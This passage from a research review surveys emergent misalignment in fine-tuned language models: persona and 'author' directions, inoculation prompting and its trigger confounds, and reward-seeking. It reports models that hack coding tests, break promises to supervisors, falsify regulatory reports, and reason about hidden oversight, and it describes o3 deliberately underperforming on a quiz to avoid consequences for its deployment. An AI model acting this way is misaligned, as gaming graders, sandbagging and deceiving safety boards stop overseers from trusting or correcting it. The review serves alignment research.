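h′ = h − UUᵀh.

This subtracts the part of h that lies along the author directions. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7 per cent of answers were misaligned. Removing the author directions throughout training reduced this to 0.0 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions gave 27.5 per cent.

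Nadaf also added the author directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning. As the strength of the addition increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent. The highest figure was well above what fine-tuning had caused. Adding a random vector of the same size caused no misalignment. But removing the author directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of its misalignment, so the directions seem to matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for showing it.

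The fall to 0.0 per cent can't show that the author directions connect one subject with another, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself. Its score for the trained behaviour dropped from 0.90 to 0.00, so it had no harmful behaviour to spread. A model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well elsewhere would have been much better evidence. Harmless fine-tuning still worked with the directions removed, so the operation didn't block all learning, but Nadaf does not treat this as independent support.

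The addition experiment avoids that problem but has its own weakness. The directions came from descriptions of an author who gives harmful guidance, so it isn't very surprising that adding them makes the model give harmful guidance. The result shows that the model has directions that can make it write like this kind of author, but only the removal experiment addresses whether fine-tuning works by shifting the model along them.

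All these measurements come from one 14-billion-parameter model, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The author directions may therefore have come from that training rather than from pretraining. Nadaf says that repeating the extraction on a model that has only been pretrained is the most valuable measurement still missing.

Tests of the prediction about several subjects gave mixed results. A fixed amount of bad data spread over four subjects led to 26.9 per cent misaligned answers, compared with an average of 15.4 per cent for single subjects. That difference could easily be due to chance, and code and finance alone reached 41.0 per cent. In a more sensitive test, Nadaf compared joint training on four subjects with a mechanical merger of four separately trained models. Joint training raised the probability of misaligned answers more, which favours the inference account.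 But the merged model scored higher on M, which also accounts for aligned answers.

### One character or many local changes

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts that the original model processed similarly to the training prompts. If fine-tuning simply switched a model to a bad author, the model should instead misbehave about equally on any question that gave it the opportunity. Li, Dai and colleagues collected 822 prompts from real users that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between this distance and the evilness of the fine-tuned model's answers was −0.73.

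That figure is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues report it from the layer of each model that gave the best result. But the pattern appeared across many layers, and models that had not had the harmful training showed almost none of it. Models that were only prompted to act evil did not show it either, which is a good reason to doubt that fine-tuning has the same effect as such a prompt.

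The format of the training data also mattered. Bad medical advice caused much less misalignment when Li and colleagues rewrote it as code that returned the same advice. Across their datasets, using a code format rather than an advice format cut misalignment by about half on average.

They also compared the internal directions that separated misaligned from aligned answers in different models. In Olmo, the direction from medical advice was similar to the one from financial advice (0.77 out of a possible 1) but unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

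Nadaf found that three separately trained models changed in nearly the same direction, with a score of 0.90. But those models were trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and in all three cases a user asks for a recommendation. The similarity may partly reflect this shared format.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the effect of subject from that of task by crossing three subjects with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring would be a greater risk as a finance tutor than as a summariser of medical texts.

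These results count against a single villain direction that works in every model and on every question, but they don't rule out character features. A model could learn to bring out a reckless character mainly when someone wants advice, which would produce the same pattern. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found partial overlap between models. It ranked attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, by their connection with misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tuned model, and at those locations activity from one model could partly replace activity from another.

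*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that a misaligned model has also partly lost the ability to keep characters apart, which is different from having settled into one of them. When models fine-tuned on harmful data answered questionnaires in the role of different people, they chose extreme ratings more often and were less consistent from one attempt to the next. In Qwen3-235B, the internal differences between roles also spanned fewer dimensions than before fine-tuning.

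If distance matters for reward hacks in the same way, a model that learns to game coding tests should misbehave most in tasks that resemble coding or have a test or check to pass. This would fit the behavior of OpenAI's hacking models, which bluffed about missing tools and removed safety checks but gave no malicious answers to general questions. It would also mean that asking a model about ruling the world is a poor way to test for the effects of reward hacking.

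### Looking for the villain in web text

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined whether these characters come from pretraining. They first repeated OpenAI's search in four openly available models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They picked 126 promising features, and 25 of these could make an aligned model misbehave while it remained coherent. Features chosen at random from the same pool almost never could. The strongest feature, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning.

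Vetter and colleagues then ran a million web documents through the models to find the ones that most strongly activated 23 of these features. They found fictional villains, stories of domination and submission, accounts by people who justified harming others, and a lot of sarcasm. The developers haven't published their pretraining data, so the documents came from a similar open collection. The matches show what the features respond to, but not which texts created the features.

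The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the documents themselves, adding a suitable user prompt to each. This didn't produce clear misalignment; the highest rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that was incoherent about a third of the time. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on these, the two Gemma models gave misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time and few incoherent ones. Questions and answers inspired by random documents had less effect (4.0 per cent against 10.4 for Gemma 3 in the same set-up).

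Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant. An answer in a villain's manner could do this because the assistant itself is speaking, whereas a story about a villain describes someone else. They could not distinguish this explanation from the possibility that some other property of text written by language models matters. If they are right, reinforcement learning on reward hacks meets one of the necessary conditions, since the hacks are always the model's own answers.

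In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the pretraining text. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, using about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per model. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most writing about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

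The pretraining text affected how the models behaved as AI assistants. On questions that offered a good and a bad action, the ordinary model chose the bad one 45 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the filtered model, 51 per cent for the model trained on text about bad AI systems, and 9 per cent for the model trained on text about good ones. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants and fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

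So stories about evil AI are probably not what allows bad advice to spread. The result is weaker evidence about pretraining in general, because the filter targeted text about AI and other non-human minds. It left in most of the human villains, swindlers and sarcastic columnists, the kinds of character that the toxic persona and related features respond to. A proper test would have to remove them too, but that would mean deleting much of the world's fiction and news, and the resulting model might not understand wrongdoing well enough to avoid it.

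Askin and colleagues took the opposite approach and used a small artificial setting with no characters in it. Each prompt was a chain of symbol groups, and each task was a rule for choosing which groups to repeat. For one task, the "aligned" answer was the last group in the chain and the "misaligned" answer was the first, so the labels had no moral content. They pretrained a small model from scratch on such prompts, trained it to give aligned answers everywhere, and then trained it to give misaligned ones for one task in one domain.

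The misaligned answers spread to other domains, and how much pretraining affected this spread depended on the task. The researchers varied the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining data from 32.5 to 100 per cent. The spread stayed between 15 and 18 per cent for the easiest task but roughly doubled for the hardest, from about 7 to 15 per cent.

This model's training data described no authors of any kind, so some spread can evidently occur without a villain. Sharing weights between similar problems seems to be enough, which fits the accumulation account. But in the artificial world, the behavior spread to the same task in a different domain, and the spread fell sharply when the task changed. This is similar to how the CoinRun agent kept running right in new levels. The inference account still better explains the much broader spread from insecure code to praise for dictators.

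### Villains and cheats

Most of this evidence concerns bad advice and insecure code. The main exception is that the toxic persona feature was more active in the GPT-4o model OpenAI trained to hack. This could reflect a slight push towards a bad character, too weak to change the model's answers. But it is a single comparison, and the model learned to hack by imitation rather than by earning rewards.

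A villain feature differs from a concept of cheating, because a villain may never game a test and a decent programmer with a deadline sometimes will. If pretraining links an exploit in a coding test to lies or sabotage elsewhere, it probably has to group different exploits together first and then associate the group with a bad character, as the invented documents may have done. The persona research is almost entirely about what happens once a bad character is involved.

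*U-Space* (2026) provides some evidence for the first step. It used 100 pairs of answers to the same tasks, with one genuine answer and one that gamed its grader in each pair. The pairs covered 33 methods of cheating, including keyword stuffing, invented citations and remarks addressed to the judge. In all three models tested, a direction computed from some of the pairs also distinguished hacked from genuine answers for methods not used to compute it. These models therefore represent something that very different cheats have in common. However, a model could have this concept without being disposed to cheat, and without its own hacks ever strengthening it.

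*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) examines models while they are learning to hack. It uses pairs of everyday sentences, none about code, to find directions for taking illegitimate shortcuts, deception and awareness of an automated evaluator. Each direction correctly sorted all 20 held-out pairs, though this was a fairly easy test because the sentences in a pair differed in little else. Still, the method lets researchers track the concept of a shortcut separately from that of a liar or a villain.

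Nobody seems to have combined these tools with the experiments on spread. One could extract a cheating direction and a set of author directions from Llama 3.3 70B, then train the model to hack with one or the other removed. If removing the author directions let the model learn to hack without becoming misaligned, that would be good evidence that hacks spread through character. If removing the cheating direction had the same effect, the concept of cheating would be part of the link too.

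Hacking may also have internal causes that have little to do with either concept. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories without any cheating to extract a direction for a task that is going badly. In difficult or impossible coding tasks, activity along this direction rose over the turns before a model hacked. Subtracting a moderate amount of it made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, but subtracting more made the model misread failing tests as passing. The direction therefore seems to be involved in noticing failure.

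The link was weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, where the direction separated hacking runs from honest successes but not from honest failures, so that model could evidently be in the same state without cheating. In Qwen, at least, some hacks look more like a response to failure than the behavior of a villainous character, and a model that cheats in response to failure would have no obvious reason to misbehave when things are going well.

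## Changing what the hack means during training

Researchers can test more directly whether the concept of cheating matters by keeping the hack the same and changing how the training prompt presents it. They can train one copy of a model with a prompt that asks for the hack and another with a prompt that doesn't, then compare how the two behave on unrelated questions. If hacking makes a model misbehave elsewhere because the model regards the hack as cheating, the copy that was asked to hack should misbehave less, even though both copies earn the same reward for the same hack.

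Nobody could have run this experiment on the looping boat, because its designers had no way of telling it that circling was fine.

### The same code as teaching material

Betley and colleagues included a comparison of this kind in the original insecure-code experiment. According to Nadaf, they fine-tuned a model on the same vulnerable code, presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model supplies insecure code nobody asked for in the original data, while in the control the user asks for it and gives a legitimate reason, in wording that varies across examples.

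The inference account predicts this result, since a helpful author would also write flawed code for a teacher who wanted some.

Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with mixed results. At the first training step, plain insecure code pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers than the educational version did on 69 per cent of 75 test prompts. The average difference was small, about 7 per cent of the push the two datasets shared. After 375 training steps, this difference no longer appeared in the model's answers. Models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for models trained on the educational version.

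These rates are weak evidence that the teaching context made things worse, because each comes from 400 answers to just eight questions and insecure code barely misaligns this model. It is safer to conclude that the control doesn't work in every model, and that a slight difference at the first step may never show up in what the model says.

### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting turns the educational control into a training method. Researchers ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts so that the model does not learn to show it unasked. Two papers with the same main title introduced it in October 2025. One of them, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), *Inoculation Prompting*, has a harmless example:

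1. Take short maths questions and rewrite the correct answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these learns to do both, even on other subjects.
2. Add the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" to the start of every training example, and leave the questions and answers as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Remove the sentence and ask the model about something else.

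GPT-4.1 then answered in English, but still often in capitals. When Tan and colleagues used a sentence about capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish without the capitals.

The likely reason is that training changes a model most where the training answers surprise it. Suppose the model answers in Spanish with probability p, and write z for the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). Training on a Spanish answer raises log p, and the strength of its push on z is

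d(log p) / dz = 1 − p.

The numbers in this example are invented. If the model would almost never choose Spanish by itself, p might be 0.01 and the push 0.99. The added sentence might raise p to 0.98, which would reduce the push to 0.02, about a fiftieth as strong. The sentence doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards capitals stays at full strength.

Nothing in this calculation concerns right and wrong. Speaking Spanish is not an offence, so the sentence can't have worked by excusing it.

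Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" against broad misalignment, and it doesn't excuse the behaviour either. They added it to three datasets: the insecure code, imitated reward hacks, and answers expressing odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each dataset normally causes some broad misalignment, and the prompt substantially reduced it in all three. If labelling the training behaviour as bad were enough to make models misaligned, this prompt should have made them worse.

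So the concept hypothesis needs to be stated more carefully. The model can still represent the hack as bad behaviour under this prompt, but the instruction to be evil already explains that behaviour, so learning to hack is less likely to teach the model that it is evil in general.

### Tests on reward hacks

The other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tests the method on coding hacks. They fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B, which had only been pretrained, on programs that pass a visible test by hard-coding its expected result. For the inoculated model, each training prompt asked for code that works on the given test but fails on most other inputs. When tested without that request, the inoculated model hacked less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same programs with ordinary prompts.

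With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model was better at coding after fine-tuning than before, although every answer it trained on was a hack. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned correct syntax and the habit of following instructions. Four instructions unrelated to hacking worked much less well.

They also compared how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training with how well it worked as an inoculation. The correlation was 0.57 for coding hacks in the model Mixtral, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.90 for a false pattern in restaurant reviews. The calculation above suggests such a correlation, since a prompt that brings out the behaviour more strongly leaves less for training to teach. In Qwen 2, however, the prompts worked even though none of them produced any hacking before training. The prompts may have made hacks more likely,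 but not likely enough to appear in a sample.

Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In the sycophancy test, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" became much less effective when "Behave" was changed to "Respond".

Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation during reinforcement learning in Countdown-Code, their arithmetic game with an editable test. They added a few lines to each training prompt to describe the loophole and tell the model that using it would make the test pass. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked on nearly every problem when the prompt included those lines, but almost never when the lines were removed. When trained without such lines, the same models kept hacking almost every time.

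In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method reduced the true reward early in training, and the reward only partly recovered. Penalising hacks or removing the cheating examples beforehand preserved more of the model's arithmetic ability. Khalifa and colleagues also didn't test for misbehaviour outside coding, so their result covers whether the hack persists, not whether it spreads.

Inoculation limited spread in Tan and colleagues' experiment on imitated reward hacks. The inoculated models still hacked without the inoculation prompt but showed much less broad misalignment. The main result for hacks learned by reinforcement learning comes from Anthropic. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation cut broad misalignment there by 75 to 90 per cent, and the company has begun using it to train Claude.

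Anthropic also took attempts that the model had produced without permission to hack, rewrote the prompts to say that hacking was fine, and fine-tuned a model on the result. This did not prevent misalignment, possibly because the model's written reasoning in those attempts still treated the hack as illicit, so the new prompts changed little about what the hack meant.

### Where permission and prohibition made little difference

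The UK reproduction doesn't fit Anthropic's result. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B six times. Five runs each added a different ending to the prompt, which asked the model to hack, said hacking was okay, forbade it, called it misaligned, or was neutral. The sixth run had no added ending. Olmo learned to hack in every run, soonest when asked to. But it disrupted the monitor and framed the colleague most often with inoculation prompts, which should have made both less common.

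This is weak evidence that permission backfires, because each ending had only one run, and runs with identical settings differed widely elsewhere in the same study. The six runs also used a KL penalty, which seems to keep misalignment low, leaving little for inoculation to remove.

Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse. Partway through training models that had already learned to hack, they added a warning that hacking was evil. One version called it a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model. They expected that a model that hacked anyway might come to see itself as bad. The reward dropped while the model briefly obeyed, then recovered. After about 50 steps, the model hacked slightly more on coding problems with contradictory tests, but its scores on the misalignment tests had barely changed.

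This result is harder to dismiss, because scores near zero had plenty of room to rise. The models never mentioned the warning in their transcripts, so training may have taught them to ignore it. If so, the warning couldn't have changed what the hack meant to them. It also came after the models had done most of their learning about hacks. Khursheed and colleagues' constitution came before the hacking, and severe misalignment still stayed near zero.

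A prohibition can also stop a model from finding the hack. When Khalifa and colleagues forbade tampering with the test in Countdown-Code, hacking stayed below 20 per cent. But under the stricter of two wordings, the model's true reward fell to zero, so it had also stopped solving problems honestly.

### A prompt that works as a trigger

The successes could have a less interesting explanation. The inoculation prompt is present throughout training but absent from the usual test. A model could learn to misbehave only when it sees that prompt, whatever the prompt says, and the misbehavior would then not show up in the test. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this "conditionalization" in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*.

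Both explanations predict good behaviour when the prompt is missing, so the usual test can't separate them. Other tests can:

| Test | If the prompt changes what the behaviour means | If the prompt is only a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Train with a fixed sentence unrelated to the behaviour | Misalignment spreads as usual | Misalignment spreads less |
| Ask for the behaviour in thousands of different wordings | Misalignment spreads less | Misalignment spreads almost as usual |
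| Look for a trained behaviour that the prompt didn't mention | It is still there | It has gone too |
| Put the training prompt back during the test | Misalignment stays low | Misalignment returns |

The results with unrelated sentences conflict. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that neither a meaningless string nor a placebo worked. The placebo closely resembled an effective prompt but left out the statement that the code contains errors. Riché and Warncke repeated seven experiments from the two original papers. In five of the seven, unrelated prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus or the persona of a perfume designer, suppressed at least some of what the model was learning.

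Their results for imitated reward hacks are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that inoculation works by changing what the hack means. Misalignment fell substantially when they trained with Qwen's default system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and tested with "You are a helpful assistant", although neither prompt mentions hacking. However, they used only one run per condition, and they conclude that the trigger effect explains only part of inoculation and that the size of this part varies between experiments.

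The results of varying the wording also support the trigger explanation in that experiment. When Riché and Warncke replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with many paraphrases that kept roughly the same meaning, the inoculation lost most of its effect on misalignment. Some paraphrases may have asked for the hack less forcefully, which would weaken true inoculation as well. The educational control is a counterexample, because users in that dataset gave varied reasons in varied words and the misalignment still largely disappeared.

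Behaviours that the prompt doesn't mention are better evidence that its meaning matters. If the prompt were just a trigger whose content didn't matter, it would have suppressed the capital letters along with the Spanish, but GPT-4.1 mostly kept the capitals. The models trained on insecure code or reward hacks likewise kept those habits while losing most of the broad misalignment. This second result is less decisive because the models had practised the habits, whereas the misalignment was a side effect that even a weak trigger might suppress first.

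Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in Spanish capitals, with one of those sentences in every prompt. "You are Bob" suppressed the Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak it, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the capitals. The name Bob had no connection with Spanish before the first round of training, so the model must have been using what it learned then. Learned associations could presumably have the same effect on cheating, though nobody seems to have tried the test with a name associated with hacking.

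### Putting the prompt back

Bringing back the training prompt is the most revealing of these tests. A real change of meaning should persist when the model sees the prompt again, but in many cases it doesn't. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, used the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt to inoculate a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against five kinds of bad advice. On average, 1.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned without a prompt, compared with 48.1 per cent with the training prompt.

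That prompt instructs the model to be evil, so some of the increase may be obedience. Dubiński and colleagues avoided this problem by training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that instructed it to do so and to be truthful and helpful about everything else. When they asked the trained model unrelated questions under the same prompt, 21.6 per cent of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written its own. Since the model had been instructed to be truthful and helpful on those questions, the prompt must have been acting as a trigger.

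Prompts with different meanings can trigger the same behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" brought back misalignment in a model they had inoculated while training it on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues brought it back with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented marker word in its prompts and reports that negating those prompts often still produced misalignment. A model that had properly understood the prompt as permission would probably not treat its negation as permission too.

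How strongly a prompt triggers the misalignment depends on more than its wording. Kwon and colleagues compared each test prompt with the training prompts by the similarity of the text and of the model's internal activity just before it answered. For the 7-billion-weight model, the amount of misalignment a prompt brought back had a correlation of 0.89 with internal similarity and 0.67 with text similarity. In a similar experiment on capital letters, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. They chose the layer of the model with the highest correlation, which inflates the internal figures, but probably not by enough to explain a gap as large as the second one. The model seems to respond to whatever it represents as the same kind of situation, which can differ a lot from what a person would consider similar.

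The educational data most clearly separate the two explanations. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational insecure code, then asked it unrelated questions in a classroom setting like the one in training. Misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1 per cent, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. So this control, which had seemed to show that intent matters, had partly hidden the misalignment in GPT-4.1.

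In GPT-4o, the teaching context seems to have prevented the misalignment. The same classroom setting produced only 0.3 per cent misaligned answers, and a template resembling code produced 0.4 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues note that when GPT-4o learns insecure code without the teaching context, prompts that recall the training raise its misalignment from 20 to 65 per cent. The prompts differed between the two cases, but that hardly explains a difference between 65 per cent and less than 1. The reason given for the code apparently changed what GPT-4o learned, rather than just making the misalignment depend on a cue.

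Reasoning may help produce this kind of change. If the model writes "the user wants an incorrect answer" before each wrong answer in the training data, every example contains an innocent explanation. Dubiński and colleagues tested this idea by training DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers written by another model. When they tested it with the training prompt, misalignment was 18.4 per cent after training on answers written without reasoning and 3.1 per cent after training on answers that included it. It was 6.3 per cent when they generated the answers with reasoning but deleted the reasoning before training. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the model learning from the explanations.

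### Inoculation without words

A method that uses no prompt challenges both explanations. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to produce the unwanted behaviour. They attach it to the model and freeze it, then train a second adapter on data that contain both wanted and unwanted behaviour. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour, the second can fit the data while learning less of it. After training, they keep only the second adapter.

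Across nine experiments, the basic version of this method strongly suppressed unwanted behaviour, though it kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompts did. It left far fewer surprising triggers. It even worked when the researchers trained a model only on French text written in a cipher. The model learned to write ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher.

The adapter contains no statement that a hack is allowed, and a cipher is neither honest nor dishonest. Inoculation can therefore work without changing a moral label, by supplying the behaviour from somewhere else during training, so its success is weaker evidence for the concept hypothesis than it first appears. The adapter could still be a kind of trigger, since the model is trained with it and tested without it, but a user couldn't type it by accident.

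None of the nine experiments involved reward hacking. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that hacks are easier to inoculate against than insecure code or a Hitler persona, because models associate hacks less strongly with bad character. They point out that the training prompt made the model give its name as Hitler again in nearly 100 per cent of answers, but led to misaligned answers in up to 31 per cent for insecure code and 11.6 per cent for the trivia lies. The order fits their idea, although the first figure measures something different from the other two.

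A decisive test for reward hacking would start with a model that becomes misaligned when it learns to hack, such as Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers would train some copies with prompts that permit hacking, worded in many different ways, and others with prompts containing equally varied but irrelevant sentences, until all the copies hacked equally often. They would then test every copy with and without its training prompts. If permission works by changing what the hack means, only the copies trained with permission should stay well behaved, even when the prompt permits hacking again.

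## Reward-seeking as a rival explanation

Experiments that permit or prohibit hacking rest on the assumption that if hacking spreads, it spreads because the model treats it as cheating. Training might instead teach the model a morally neutral lesson, to work out what the grader rewards and do it. Such a model would game a flawed coding test and solve the problem honestly when the test was sound, because that would score well in each case.

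Reward-seeking is acting on a belief about what the grader will reward, whatever users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) counts anything that judges a model's output as a grader, including a monitor that watches the model after release. The paper also distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that always skips difficult tests because skipping has worked before is reward hacking, but it may have no belief about a grader. A reward-seeking model may never hack if its grader is good.

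### What each explanation predicts

The table compares reward-seeking with a cheating character and with the more modest possibility that a model learns only a set of tricks.

| What training taught the model | New task with a different flaw (distance 3) | No score to gain (distance 4) | If the model comes to believe its grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of tricks | Hacks if a trick it knows fits | Behaves as before | Changes little |
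| Reward-seeking | Hacks wherever it can guess how the score works | Mostly behaves as before | Becomes more honest |
| A cheating character | Hacks | Lies or does harm | Keeps cheating, at least some of the time |

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B hacked more on new tasks but hardly misbehaved elsewhere. That fits reward-seeking better than a cheating character, though their hacking rose too unevenly to fit either perfectly. Reward-seeking can't explain the insecure-code experiment, because the experiment involved no score and no plausible grader would give points for praising dictators. Persona features explain that result better.

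The predictions for distance 4 are less clear-cut in practice, because a reward-seeker can guess at a score that nobody mentioned or that is unrelated to the request. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Reward-seeking makes good results on misalignment tests harder to trust. Most of these tests look like tests, so a reward-seeking model may infer that the evaluator wants good behaviour and behave well. Its misalignment score would then be near zero, like a well-behaved model's, but it might act differently when it expected nobody to check.

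### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

Good graders usually reward what users want, so watching a model please both does not reveal which one it is following. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used synthetic document fine-tuning to make the two disagree. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes the method:

1. Pick a choice with no right answer, such as whether a program puts its text in single or double quotation marks.
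2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers double marks and users prefer single ones.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on similar documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses double marks.

The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate minus the second's. For example, if the rates were 70 and 30 per cent, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap.

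The documents have to describe both parties because a model may treat one party's wishes as evidence of the other's. In an early trial, the researchers taught a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership only that European law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership wanted that style too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each version, covering three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation, in both directions. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whichever party it was paired with. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later versions had just been better at absorbing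 documents, those gaps should also have grown.

The rise was pronounced in two of the study's four sets of tasks, and the results were mixed in the other two.

The researchers then replaced the style choice with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. This table shows how often it broke the promise.

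| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing; leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. But believing that the grader rewarded honesty stopped most of its dishonesty. A model with a cheating character should have broken more promises even when it believed this. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, also produced a small gap in the early version and a large one in the late version.

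All of this evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short, simple tasks. The researchers also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results. If another model showed no gap, it would be hard to tell whether the model wasn't a reward-seeker or the documents hadn't worked.

### The same test on reward hackers

Højmark and colleagues also tested two reward hackers from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained them from GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, the same starting models that Yudelson and Ivanov used. On short programming tasks, the average grader gap for one style choice was 33 points in the original GPT-OSS and 86 in the hacker trained from it. For Kimi, the corresponding gaps were 2 and 15 points.

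The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so Højmark and colleagues infer that the models acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. Yudelson and Ivanov, however, had concluded that their models learned a set of tricks and only a mild inclination to use them.

Both could be right, because the invented documents told the models what the grader rewarded, whereas the models in Yudelson and Ivanov's maze task had to find this out for themselves and seldom did.

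The comparison also lacks a control copy of the model trained on the same tasks with sound tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each hacker with the original model, so the larger gaps may come from reinforcement learning in general and not from hacking. The o3 results make this plausible, because the model sided increasingly with the grader even though successful hacking was very rare in that run. If so, hacking and reward-seeking could appear together without either causing the other.

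The researchers tested the hackers only on style choices. A more informative test would be to teach the hackers that their grader rewards an honest admission of failure, then give them coding problems they can pass only by cheating. A reward-seeker should mostly stop hacking, while a model that had learned a set of tricks or a cheating character should mostly continue.

### Misaligned actions without a misaligned persona

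In a report on the same o3 run, OpenAI studied what it calls "metagaming", reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the scenario in the prompt. Metagaming became more common during training, both on misalignment tests and on difficult engineering tasks. It increased even in a test where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase.

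In one misalignment test, the model privately answers a survey that will help decide what it is allowed to do in future. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. The dishonest option is to change the copy. In its reasoning, the model considered whether a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers.

The model often took misaligned actions. On the test with regulatory reports, the late version did so in 95.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.7 per cent for the o3 OpenAI released. But its reasoning never showed anything like o3-mini's "bad boy" persona, so a model can evidently show many of the behaviours measured by misalignment tests without adopting a villainous persona.

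That doesn't mean reward-seeking is the cause. In the survey test, reasoning about oversight increased during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. OpenAI adds that the model's written reasoning doesn't directly reveal why it took these actions. The instructions in the regulatory test also push the model strongly towards a goal, so some of the 95.2 per cent may be due to obedience.

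In another test, the model reads that scoring above a threshold on a quiz will prevent its deployment. The model underperformed on purpose in 1.7 per cent of attempts at the end of this run, and the released o3 did so in 10.8 per cent. This increase is difficult to explain as a simple desire for high scores. OpenAI thinks the released model was at least partly trying to avoid the consequences of a high score for its deployment or abilities.

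Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that motives similar to reward-seeking, such as trying to get deployed, are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. A model trying to get deployed would do what its grader rewards in most tests, but it could deliberately fail one if failing kept it in use.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

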